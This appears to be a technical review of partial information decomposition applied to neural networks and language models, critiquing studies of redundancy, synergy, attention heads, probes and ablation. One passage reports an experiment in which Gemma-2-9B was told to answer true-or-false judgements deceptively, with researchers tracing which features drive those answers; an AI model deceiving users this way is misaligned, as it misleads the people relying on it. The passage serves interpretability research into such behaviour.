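In further networks, they silenced one randomly chosen neuron of a layer on every training example, a form of dropout. The layer's vulnerability fell about a hundredfold, with almost no effect on accuracy. Removing a neuron from such a layer after training lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 points in the ordinary networks. Average redundancy rose only moderately, and only in the first of the three layers, so a layer can become much more robust without many more neurons individually carrying information about the label.

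### An autoencoder with 2,048 sources

To test the averages on a larger scale, Gutknecht and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on 100,000 pictures of faces. The target was the input image, and each activation in a layer was a source, so a layer had up to 2,048 sources. When the middle layer, the narrowest, had 128 neurons, average redundancy was higher in the layers that rebuild the image than in the layers of the same size that compress it. Average vulnerability was about zero in every layer. Among networks with only 12 to 20 neurons in the middle layer, those with wider middle layers had higher redundancy and lower vulnerability.

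The zero vulnerability may have little to do with faces or autoencoders. Identifying one of 100,000 equally likely images takes log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits, and hundreds of activations with eight levels each can easily hold that much. If a layer's activations identify the image even when any one of them is missing, vulnerability is zero whatever the network has learned. This is the earlier problem of a finite dataset in which nearly every example has its own pattern of activations.

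If every layer carries the full 16.6 bits, average redundancy is just the sum of the information each activation carries on its own, divided by 16.6. Gutknecht and colleagues suggest that the rebuilding layers are more redundant because the narrow layer has lost some information about the image, which leaves more room for copies. But 128 neurons with eight levels each can hold up to 384 bits, so the narrow layer need not lose any of the 16.6 bits. Measuring the total information in each layer would show whether it does lose any.

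### What pairs of neurons can and cannot reveal

Earlier work mostly applied the decomposition to pairs of neurons. In 2017, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan used Williams and Beer's measure on random pairs of neurons in restricted Boltzmann machines, simple networks that learn to generate data like their training examples. They found that unique information about the label increased late in training and took this as a sign that neurons were specialising. Gutknecht and colleagues point out that the same result could occur if different groups of neurons encoded different properties, with many neurons in each group encoding the same one. Two neurons from different groups would then appear to hold unique information, even though the layer could lose either one without losing information. Analysing pairs also misses any synergy among three or more neurons, and Ehrlich and colleagues' results suggest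 that such synergy matters most early in training.

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, also averaged over pairs but used the state of the whole next layer as the target. In networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons, dropout increased redundancy. Removing the neurons with the most synergy hurt performance more than removing those with the least, especially on the XOR task.

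Proca and colleagues then looked at networks that learn more than one task. When a simulated agent moved from a two-input XOR task to a three-input one, synergy rose, even though the agent didn't fully master the new task. Synergy didn't rise when the new task only required walking further to the reward. In another experiment, they trained recurrent networks, which carry activations from one time step to the next, on pairs of decision tasks. When the two tasks used different sets of inputs, networks that practised both together had more synergy and higher accuracy than networks that learned one after the other and partly forgot the first. When both tasks used the same inputs, the order of training made little difference. They conclude that synergy supports flexible learning by combining different sources of information.

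The choice of measures weakens this conclusion. Proca and colleagues checked that their results held under both Williams and Beer's measure and minimum mutual information, but both give false synergy for the earlier two-bit copy, whose target, like a whole layer, has several components. A network that kept its two sets of inputs in separate neurons could therefore look more synergistic as it learned to use both. Repeating the analysis with the optimisation, which gives no synergy for the copy, would be a useful test.

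### Finding the neurons that pass the label on

All these studies ask what neurons reveal about a target, whether or not that information reaches the output. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, look for the neurons that carry information from the input's label to the network's answer. They divide a hidden layer into a candidate group, Y_R, and the other neurons, Y₀. The relay information of the group is the information that the label, the answer and Y_R all share, given Y₀. If the hidden layer fully determines the answer, this simplifies to

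I(label; answer | Y₀).

In other words, it is the information that the label and the answer still share once we know the neurons outside the group. As with vulnerability, information that the other neurons already provide does not count toward a neuron's contribution.

Testing every possible subset of 20 neurons would take about a million calculations. Hintze and Adami instead start with all the neurons and repeatedly remove the one whose loss reduces relay information the least. They tested this search on a network with a known layout, built by joining ten small networks that each used two hidden neurons to recognise one digit, and it found the right neurons. In an ordinary MNIST network with 20 hidden neurons, disrupting neurons with high relay information caused the predicted failures.

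The search can fail when neurons hold copies of the same information. Suppose three neurons together pass on the label and two others together do the same. Removing any one of the five loses no information, so all five are tied for removal and the search may end with either set. Hintze and Adami suggest following every tied option, which would take much longer, but they didn't try it because they expect few networks to contain redundant sets. Gutknecht and colleagues' results cast doubt on that expectation, at least for networks trained with dropout.

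In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) applied a similar three-way quantity to a network that identifies 2,000 computer-generated faces. They wanted to separate the facial features that matter for the decision from others that a hidden layer also represents, so they measured the information that each feature shares with both the layer and the network's response. They call this quantity redundancy, but it is co-information, in which redundancy and synergy can cancel each other out.

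### Training neurons to produce a chosen atom

The infomorphic networks mentioned earlier use the atoms as training objectives. In *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025) give each neuron two kinds of input, the data it processes and a context that guides its learning. The neuron's output is the target of the decomposition, and the two inputs are the sources. Makkeh and colleagues measure the atoms with shared exclusions.

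For digit recognition, ten neurons each receive an MNIST image as data and, as context, a signal indicating whether the image shows that neuron's digit. They are trained mainly for redundancy, so that each neuron outputs the information the image and label share. Small rewards for the other atoms keep neurons from settling on a constant output. Tested without the labels, the network reached 89.7% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Without its label signal, each neuron performs the same calculation as logistic regression, so the network could at best match that method.

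A different goal makes the neurons divide up the input. Makkeh and colleagues trained eight neurons on images of eight horizontal bars, each present or absent at random. Each neuron received the outputs of the other seven as context and maximised the unique information from the image. Almost all of them learned to represent different bars, and together they carried nearly all 8 bits. Occasionally two neurons learned the same bar, which appeared in their atoms as low unique information and high redundancy.

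Maximising redundancy between an outside pattern and the activity of the other neurons also produced a memory network. With 100 neurons, it could restore damaged patterns and stored more patterns than a classical Hopfield network, an older design for the same purpose. *Redundancy maximization as a principle of associative memory learning in Hopfield networks* applies the decomposition to Hopfield networks themselves, with a neuron's input from the other neurons as one source and its correct output as the other.

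## Applying the decomposition to language models

A language model can have hundreds of attention heads, and each one outputs a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), which is far too much for a full decomposition. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) reduces each head's output to one number per token and decomposes the heads two at a time. The paper concludes that the middle layers of language models rely mainly on synergy and the outer layers on redundancy, and that the synergistic heads matter most to what a model can do.

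### Decomposing pairs of heads over time

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave each model 60 prompts, with tasks ranging from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue, and had it generate 100 tokens for each. At every token they recorded the norm, or length, of each head's output. This gave them a series of 100 numbers per prompt for each head, showing how strongly it responded at each step.

In the earlier studies, the target was usually a label. Here it is the heads' own next step. For two heads, A and B, the quantity to decompose is how much their norms at one token reveal about their norms at the next:

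I(Aₜ,Bₜ; Aₜ₊₁,Bₜ₊₁).

Mediano and colleagues developed a method for this called integrated information decomposition. At each of the two steps, a piece of information can be redundant, unique to A, unique to B or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, called atoms. For example, information that is unique to A at one step and redundant at the next has been copied to B. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use only two of the atoms. Persistent redundancy is information that each head carries at both steps, and persistent synergy is information that is available only from the two heads together at both steps.

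For each head, they average the redundancy and synergy atoms over all the pairs it belongs to. They then rank the heads by each average and use the difference between the two ranks to order all of a model's heads from most redundant to most synergistic.

The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the parts were "experts" (blocks of the network that run only for some tokens) instead of heads. In Pythia-1B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training, the pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually. The architecture didn't change during training, so the model must have learned the pattern.

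A separate group, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the method to Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models answering ten school maths questions. They also found the synergistic heads in the middle layers. But synergy rose gradually with depth when they used the norms of each layer's other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), so the middle peak may be specific to attention.

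Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare the pattern to the human brain, where earlier work with the same method found redundancy in sensory and motor areas and synergy in areas linked to complex thought. In both the brain and the language models, the network of synergistic links had short paths between its parts, while the network of redundant links divided into separate clusters.

### What the scores measure

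A norm measures how strongly a head responds but discards the direction of its output, which carries most of the content. If a head's output has the same length for red and blue objects but points in opposite directions, its norm contains no information about colour. The scores therefore describe how the heads' strengths vary together, and two heads could combine information in a complex way that their norms don't reflect. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification.

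The measure of redundancy is a more serious problem. Their methods section gives Williams and Beer's measure, while Riedl and Rosas report that the study used minimum mutual information. (Rosas is an author of both papers.) The choice makes no difference in three simple cases where each head's norm has two equally likely levels:

| Two heads | Total information | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
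|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, and the shared level persists | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| Independent, and each level persists | 2 bits | 0 | 2 |
| Levels change at random, but their XOR persists | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the two heads are unrelated. Each repeats its own last level, so the natural description is 1 bit of unique information in each. The method finds those 2 unique bits, but it also adds 2 bits of synergy and cancels the excess with negative atoms elsewhere. Two unrelated heads therefore get twice the synergy of a pair that holds its information jointly. This is the two-bit copy problem again, in a setting where every target has two components.

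Minimum mutual information is a standard choice for Gaussian variables, but that doesn't justify using it here, because norms are never negative and so are not exactly Gaussian. The agreement among measures for Gaussian variables also covers only one-dimensional targets.

The "synergistic" middle layers might therefore be layers where each head's strength changes slowly and independently of the others. The heads in the outer layers might score as redundant because their strengths rise and fall together, for instance at every punctuation mark. Training could also produce this pattern, so the Pythia result doesn't rule it out. Riedl and Rosas recommend two checks that would help, neither of which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe. The first is to run the whole calculation on small systems with known answers, including one like the second row. The second is to compare the scores with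 those from series shuffled in blocks, which keeps each head's own pattern of change but breaks its timing relative to other heads.

Ranking also discards the amounts of synergy and redundancy. Some heads will always rank as the most synergistic, even if redundancy exceeds synergy in every pair, so the ranks can't show that synergy dominates a layer. Because the method measures only pairs of heads, it misses any information that requires three or more together.

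### Do the synergistic heads matter more?

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested the ranking by interfering with the models. They switched off heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In all four models, the probabilities changed more than when they switched off heads in random order. They then added noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter, less for a random quarter, and least for the most redundant quarter.

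These results show that the ranking picks out important heads, but not that synergy makes them important, because the comparisons don't match heads by layer. The random heads came from the whole model, whereas the synergistic ones were concentrated in the middle. In a model with 24 layers, damaging the top quarter of heads could at worst wipe out six neighbouring layers, while damaging a random quarter would leave most of every layer intact. A fairer test would compare the most and least synergistic heads within each layer.

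There is some evidence that location matters by itself. In a test that didn't use synergy scores, Zhang and colleagues skipped whole layers and found that skipping the middle ones disturbed later layers the most. They also found that middle layers represent abstract patterns. A classifier trained on a middle layer to recognise patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" could often recognise the same pattern in different words. Their own test on attention heads gave the same order of damage as the noise test, but they don't describe matching heads by layer either.

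However, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which models lost little when researchers removed middle layers. If those layers are usually dispensable, their location alone wouldn't explain the damage. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies used tasks that didn't require models to integrate much information. That is possible, but the within-layer comparison would be more informative than either argument.

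In the last experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained parts of a model instead of damaging them. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, and updated only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. Under supervised training, where the model imitates worked solutions, the three halves gave similar results.

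The gap in accuracy between the synergistic and redundant halves was about 5.0 times the variation between runs, and the gap between the synergistic and random halves was about 1.4 times. These ratios measure consistency and can be large even when the gap is small. For example, if accuracy varied by half a percentage point between runs, a gap of 2.5 points would give a ratio of 5.0. Each condition had five runs, and for each run the researchers reported the checkpoint that scored best on MATH itself, which makes all the accuracies somewhat too high.

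They argue that the two kinds of training differ because reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, which needs synergy, while supervised training promotes memorisation, which can happen anywhere in the network. But the two experiments also used different training data, and the trained halves again came from different layers. Whatever its cause, the result could help someone decide which heads to train, but it comes from a single small model.

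Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, define synergy by intervention. They replace the outputs of some of a model's parts with values from other inputs, then measure each part's gain, which is how much restoring it reduces the model's error. They measure this gain for the part alone and after restoring each combination of the other parts. A part's redundancy is its gain alone minus its smallest gain in any combination, and its synergy is its largest gain minus its gain alone. If either of two attention heads is enough for the right answer, each helps alone but adds nothing once the other is restored, so both are redundant. If both heads are necessary, each helps only once the other is restored, so both are synergistic.

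Aghilar and colleagues applied this to ten heads from the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "John gave a drink to". The method separated backup heads, which are redundant, from pairs that work only together. It avoids the problem of the two unrelated heads because the target is the model's answer rather than the heads' own later activity. Its drawbacks are that ten heads already have 1,024 combinations and that the values depend on which inputs supply the replacements. Nobody has yet checked whether heads that rank as synergistic by their norms are also synergistic in this sense.

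### Redundancy among triples of heads

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, reports the opposite of synergy. He gave GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama 500 maths questions and recorded which tokens each head attended to most. For three heads in the same layer, he then calculated

(H₁₂ + H₁₃ + H₂₃) − (H₁ + H₂ + H₃) − H₁₂₃,

where each H is the entropy of one head's record or of several heads' records together. A positive score indicates net synergy and a negative one net redundancy. Every triple he computed had a negative score.

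The sample is too small to support this. With 500 questions, no entropy can exceed ln 500 = 6.215 nats, and a head reaches that limit if its record differs for every question. Nearly all pairs of heads in BERT's first layer shared about 6.215 nats, so their records must have been unique or almost unique. All seven entropies in the formula are then 6.215, and the score is −6.215 regardless of how the heads behave. In GPT-2's first layer, one head had a more repetitive record, and its pairs shared only about 5.4 nats. If the other heads are at the limit, a triple with that head should score about −5.4, and Bouchaffra gives −5.403 for one such triple. The negative scores therefore reflect the number of questions rather than the behavior of the heads.

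Even with enough data, the result would be hard to compare with the work on norms, because Bouchaffra looked at where heads attend, while Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues looked at how strongly they respond. His score also doesn't include a target or time, and redundancy and synergy can cancel in it. His detailed results for GPT-2 and BERT come from the first layer, where Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found redundancy, so the two studies don't clearly disagree.

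He also scored the importance of each head in TinyLlama by adding its entropy to half the information it shares with each other head in its layer. The highest-scoring heads were in layers 8 to 16 of 22. Since this score rewards shared information, synergy isn't the only property that distinguishes the middle layers. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing a random 20% raised it to about 38.

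### Images and text as the two sources

In a model that answers questions about pictures, the picture and the question are natural choices for the sources. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) decomposes the information these two sources carry about the model's answer, for 26 models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The target is the model's answer, whether or not it is correct.

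They summarise the image and the text by averaging each one's embeddings, the vectors that the model receives as input. To find what the model would answer from the text alone, they replace the image's embeddings with random noise of the same mean and spread. They replace the text's embeddings in the same way to find what it would answer from the image alone. They train a neural network to estimate the optimisation measure of redundancy.

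The image alone carried little information about the answer, so the redundant information and the information unique to the image were both small. This is expected, because an image can't determine whether the answer is A or B without the question. It also makes the decomposition more trustworthy, because the result depends little on how redundancy is defined. Any measure without negative atoms must give almost no redundancy, and synergy is approximately the information that the image adds once the text is known.

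The table shows rank correlations across the 26 models, where 1 means that two quantities put the models in the same order.

| Questions | Synergy and accuracy | Text-only information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general) | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot (relations between objects) | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
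| PMC-VQA (medical) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy were more accurate and lost more accuracy when the image was removed. On the other two benchmarks, synergy was lower, text-only information was higher, and neither was strongly related to accuracy. Xiu and colleagues think models are limited on these questions by a lack of knowledge that the image can't supply, such as medical facts. The 26 models come from only 11 families, and models in a family resemble each other, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 26 independent models.

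The InternVL and Qwen-VL model families relied more on synergy, while the Gemma 3 and Cambrian families relied more on the text alone. These differences persisted across the question sets. Larger models didn't consistently rely more on the text.

To see where the synergy arises, Xiu and colleagues converted each layer's activations directly into answer probabilities, a technique called the logit lens. Synergy appeared in the middle-to-late layers, often dipped, and then jumped at the final layer. Text-only information usually peaked just before the final layer. These results need not conflict with the finding that late layers are redundant, because that analysis used pairs of heads as the sources and their next norms as the target. A late layer could combine image and text while its heads respond in similar ways.

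Xiu and colleagues also repeated the two-stage training of LLaVA-1.5. The first stage trains only the component that translates image features into the language model's format, and synergy stayed low throughout. Synergy rose in the second stage, when the language model itself learned from questions and instructions about images. It grew more in the version with 7 billion parameters than in the one with 13 billion, where text-only information grew more.

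Some researchers use "synergy" more loosely. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, hide the image or the text from an attention head and measure how much the direction of its output changes. They call a head a synergy head if neither source clearly dominates. A head that only added an image vector to a text vector could qualify, although nothing in it would require both sources. Qin and colleagues state that their score is not true synergy. They found that models tend to describe things that aren't in the picture when the balance between image and text in these heads shifts, and that restoring the balance reduces these errors.

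### Decomposing written reasoning

Models that reason at length often repeat themselves. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, look for this repetition in the text a model writes, without using its activations. The two sources are the current reasoning step and all the steps before it, and the target is the final answer. They use another model to generate up to 50 versions of each problem and its solution with different numbers, convert each piece of text into a vector, and group the vectors into ten clusters. They count a step as repetitive if its redundancy with earlier steps is more than 1.25 times both its unique information and its synergy.

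On PRMBench, a dataset of worked solutions with labels for redundant steps, the method identified those steps with 61.9% accuracy, compared with 51.6% for a simple measure of text similarity. Three variables of ten clusters each give 1,000 possible combinations, but there are only about 50 examples, so sampling error may account for some of the mistakes. Halder and colleagues also report correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between a solution's repetitiveness and its length. This is partly because their score counts repetitive steps, and a longer solution has more steps to count. More convincingly, a model trained on the less repetitive of two solutions to each problem wrote shorter solutions with similar accuracy.

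*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) also decomposes text, but uses a language model to take the measurements. Two passages are the sources and a third is the target. The method controls which passages the model can attend to and measures how much the sources help it predict the target, both separately and together.

### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

People often call an AI system's ability "emergent" when they can't trace it to any one component. Riedl and Rosas argue that such claims are too vague to compare or dispute, and that synergy would make them testable. Under their criterion, a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters to the task. They apply the criterion to attention heads, to groups of AI agents, and to people working with AI.

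One of the tests they describe looks at some property V of the whole system and asks whether V predicts its own future better than the parts do:

Ψ = I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ;Vₜ₊₁),

where each Xₖ is one part. If two bits change at random but their XOR persists, and V is the XOR, then Ψ is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, so the test detects synergy. If three parts are copies of one persistent bit and V is that bit, Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2 bits. Redundancy can therefore hide synergy, and Riedl and Rosas treat a negative result as inconclusive.

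Another test decomposes the information that two parts carry about their joint future and counts any positive synergy as a capacity for emergence. With minimum mutual information as the redundancy measure, this test has the problem described earlier. It assigns 1 bit of synergy to two agents that ignore each other and repeat their own last choice, each with two equally likely options. Ψ correctly gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits if V is the pair of choices, and the optimisation measure also gives zero. Unless researchers also compare the result with suitably shuffled data, a test meant to settle disputes about emergence depends on the choice of redundancy measure, which is itself disputed.

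Riedl and Rosas raise several objections and respond to them. One is that simpler measures would be enough. They agree that such measures are useful and often more practical, but say that the vocabulary of redundancy and synergy is needed to explain what those measures capture. Another objection is that attention heads, groups of agents and human teams have little in common. They answer that whether findings in one carry over to another is an empirical question.

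Synergy also differs from ability. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which ten AI agents each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Groups showed synergy, but neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success. Groups did well when they had both, which the researchers interpret as different roles combined with a shared goal.

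In Riedl and Rosas's example with people, users improved with an AI's help even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone. Perhaps the AI only reminded users of things they already knew. Riedl and Rosas reply that this would still be synergy, because the knowledge showed up only through the interaction. Their reply follows from their definition, but then the criterion can't distinguish a new capability from existing knowledge that a good prompt brought out.

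The study of attention heads only partly meets the criterion. Its target is the heads' own next norms, not an outcome that matters to the task, and the link to the task comes from the experiments that damaged or trained the heads. Riedl and Rosas nonetheless say that the synergistic heads are causally necessary for tasks that require integration. They are more cautious in their own guidelines, where they warn that pairwise rankings miss higher-order synergy and need a comparison with shuffled data, and that synergy in a system's behaviour doesn't prove that its mechanism combines the parts.

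Riedl and Rosas also propose falsifiable predictions. One concerns grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begins to generalise. They predict that the balance in such a network will flip from redundancy to synergy during the jump in test accuracy. If the balance instead changes smoothly with training accuracy, they would count the prediction as false.

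## Checking whether the network uses the information a split finds

Suppose one unit in a layer encodes an object's colour, another encodes its shape, and the next layer gives the colour unit a weight of zero. An information map of the layer correctly shows 1 bit about colour, but changing the objects' colours would not change the output. The map would be the same if the output depended only on colour, because the information a unit carries about a property doesn't depend on the weights the next layer applies to that unit.

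### Information that is present but unused

Researchers have long faced this problem with probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. A probe may be accurate only because it can learn the task itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced a control that trains the same probe on arbitrary labels, with one assigned to each word in the vocabulary. If the probe does almost as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is poor evidence about the activations. But passing this control shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the network uses it.

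In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses a property. They removed the information about it that a probe could read and measured how the model's behaviour changed. As *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) recounts, the model did not necessarily need a property that was easy to read. This kind of removal test works only if it removes all of the property and nothing else.

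*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) used a task with a known correct method. Small transformers completed strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A probe could read the depth of nesting fairly well, but removing the directions it used did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link. However, further tests suggested that depth and distance help determine where the network attends. The experiment therefore shows that the network did not need the removed directions, but it does not show that the network ignores depth.

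Tiwari and colleagues looked for the same gap in Gemma-2-9B, which they told to answer deceptively when judging statements true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder to break one layer's activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched a truth probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number of features from the probe's list alone changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

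Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. When they ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, at 12.2% versus 8.5%. The small overlap between the lists is better evidence that a probe's weights don't show what the model uses.

Information can even reach the last layer without determining the answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the right answer from about 50 candidates in 73.9% of the cases where the model had answered incorrectly.

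A low value on an information map also doesn't show that a part of the network is unused. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the patches that showed objects changed the answer, although a probe recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those patches, but replacing their activations had no effect.

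The check in both directions replaces the part's activations with those from another input and compares the output with a prediction made beforehand. If the part holds colour and the network uses it, replacing a red ball's activations in that part with a blue object's should make the network give the answer for a blue ball.

### Independence does not fix what a part means

As the earlier XOR code showed, a colour bit can be paired with shape itself or with colour XOR shape. Both pairs are independent and complete, so we can't use those two properties to tell whether the second part holds shape or colour XOR shape.

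A swap can show whether the second part holds plain shape or the XOR of shape and colour. Changing the colour bit turns a red ball into a blue ball if the second part holds plain shape, but into a blue cube if it holds the XOR. The colour swaps by He and Toyoizumi left the shape unchanged, which is evidence for the plain code. But a person had to look at the pictures and recognise the shapes, so the evidence came from outside the split.

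*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this for continuous variables. Two or more independent variables can be transformed in infinitely many ways that make every new variable depend on every old one but leave the joint distribution unchanged.

One such transformation is easy to work out. Suppose colour and shape each vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1.

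1. Convert each value to the matching point on a bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28.
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Independent bell curves of equal width stay independent under any rotation.
3. Convert both values back to the range from 0 to 1.

An object with colour 0.9 and shape 0.5 now has the values 0.82 and 0.82. Changing only its colour to 0.5 changes both values to 0.5. The new variables are as independent as the old ones, but each one mixes colour and shape. A method that uses only the images can't determine which pair of variables produced them, and a code that separates one pair must mix the other.

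Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. Random starting points and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Stronger penalties generally made the dimensions of the sampled codes less correlated. But researchers usually work with the average code for each image, without the random noise, and for most methods the dimensions of the average codes became more correlated. An independence test should therefore use the same version of the code as the later analysis.

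The theorem covers arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that favours one solution. Later methods make such structure explicit, some by comparing several collections of data. Suppose we add a second collection, in which three-quarters of the objects are balls and objects are still equally likely to be red or blue. Colour and shape stay independent, but colour and the XOR now share 0.19 bits, so we can rule out that pair. Shape and the XOR are still independent, so ruling out that pair takes a third collection, with more red objects than blue.

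Other methods use segments of a recording, or pairs of inputs that differ in only a few properties. In *Beyond ICA*, Wu (2026) proves that the hidden variables can be recovered without labels, up to a linear mixing, if they form several bell-shaped clusters and the process producing the data consists of linear pieces. Separating the variables fully requires a further assumption about the clusters.

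Limiting the permitted codes also helps. If independent sources mix linearly and at most one is Gaussian, classical independent component analysis recovers them, apart from their order and scale. Huang and Hahn's restriction to rotations also rules out many of the alternatives in the theorem, if their assumption about right angles holds.

Getting the same parts each time the training is repeated doesn't establish what those parts represent. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes between getting the same representation in every run and matching the factors behind the data. If every run learned colour and the XOR, the results would be consistent, but calling the second part "shape" would still be wrong.

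### Values that change with the data

Making every ball red, as in the earlier example, changes three of the four entries in the map of a colour unit and a shape unit, even though the network is unchanged. The colour unit's information about colour falls from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, and each unit now also carries 0.31 bits about the other property.

The method of He and Toyoizumi assumes that the inputs have the same statistics in every task, so their results hold only for inputs with those statistics.

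Correlated properties can also cause a part to be mislabeled. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts whether a word is a noun or a verb. Most words are usually one or the other, so the probe may be detecting which word it is given rather than the part of speech. Testing the probe on words that were not in its training data would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

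In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied such correlations deliberately. They generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, then made pairs of properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. Probes identified the properties about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, and less well above that. One type of sparse autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, did not get much worse even when the properties were perfectly correlated.

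A change in the data can also make information harder to read without affecting what the network does. In Sharma and colleagues' bracket experiment, the base networks stayed at least 99.4% accurate on longer and more deeply nested strings, but probes for depth and distance no longer predicted the actual values well.

*Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory* (2020) measures information without relying on a dataset. It sets each unit in a layer independently to a random level, with all levels equally likely, and measures how much information about these settings reaches the next layer. A colour unit with outgoing weights of zero would score zero, so the measure also partly captures whether the network uses the unit's information.

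However, most of these random combinations may never occur in practice, and the values depend on how finely the researchers divide the range of activations. The method also takes a lot of computation. Layers of about six units needed 10 million samples each, and the researchers had to shrink the digit images to 5 by 5 pixels. For larger networks, it is more practical to repeat the split on a second collection in which the properties are correlated differently.

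### Averages that hide single examples

Mutual information is an average over inputs. Suppose one unit copies the colour of every object but makes a mistake 11% of the time, so it carries half a bit about colour. Another unit copies the colour of balls perfectly and switches off for cubes. It also carries half a bit on average, with 1 bit for balls and 0 for cubes. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters if the network fails on blue cubes.

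The average can hide cases where a part is misleading. The first unit supplies log₂(0.89/0.5) = 0.83 bits when it copies the colour correctly, but log₂(0.11/0.5) = −2.18 bits when it copies it incorrectly.

Averages over interventions have the same weakness. Tiwari and colleagues found that removing the shared features changed 90 of 800 answers (about 11%), 86 of them from "true" to "false". The features seem to supply evidence for "true", so removing them made the model say "false" more often without making it more accurate.

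The remedy is to break the results down by class and report errors separately. The reduced codes of He and Toyoizumi, which hold only the information a task requires from each part, can be inspected one example at a time. Results should also be broken down by training run. When Sharma and colleagues trained networks to match verbs with their subjects, blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of the four runs, but not in the fourth, where the network had evidently learned another route.

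### What interventions add

Interventions can show overlaps that a statistical test misses. Mueller and colleagues found that most features from their sparse autoencoders were related to only one property. They then increased the best feature for each property and measured the effect on that property and on the others. In Gemma-2-2B, with one common type of autoencoder and weakly correlated properties, the effect on the intended property averaged about a quarter of the total effect on the other properties.

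Increasing two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features didn't interact. Parts can therefore be separate in this sense and still affect the same properties of the output. How much their effects overlap is less certain, because Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its normal maximum, which may have unusual side effects. They also measured the results with probes on the last layer rather than in the text the model wrote.

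### Ablation and the parts that take over

Ablation fails when a part has a copy. If two units both hold the colour, removing either one changes nothing, so each looks useless when tested alone.

When GPT-2 completes sentences such as "John gave a drink to", three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changed the gap between the two names' scores, normally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

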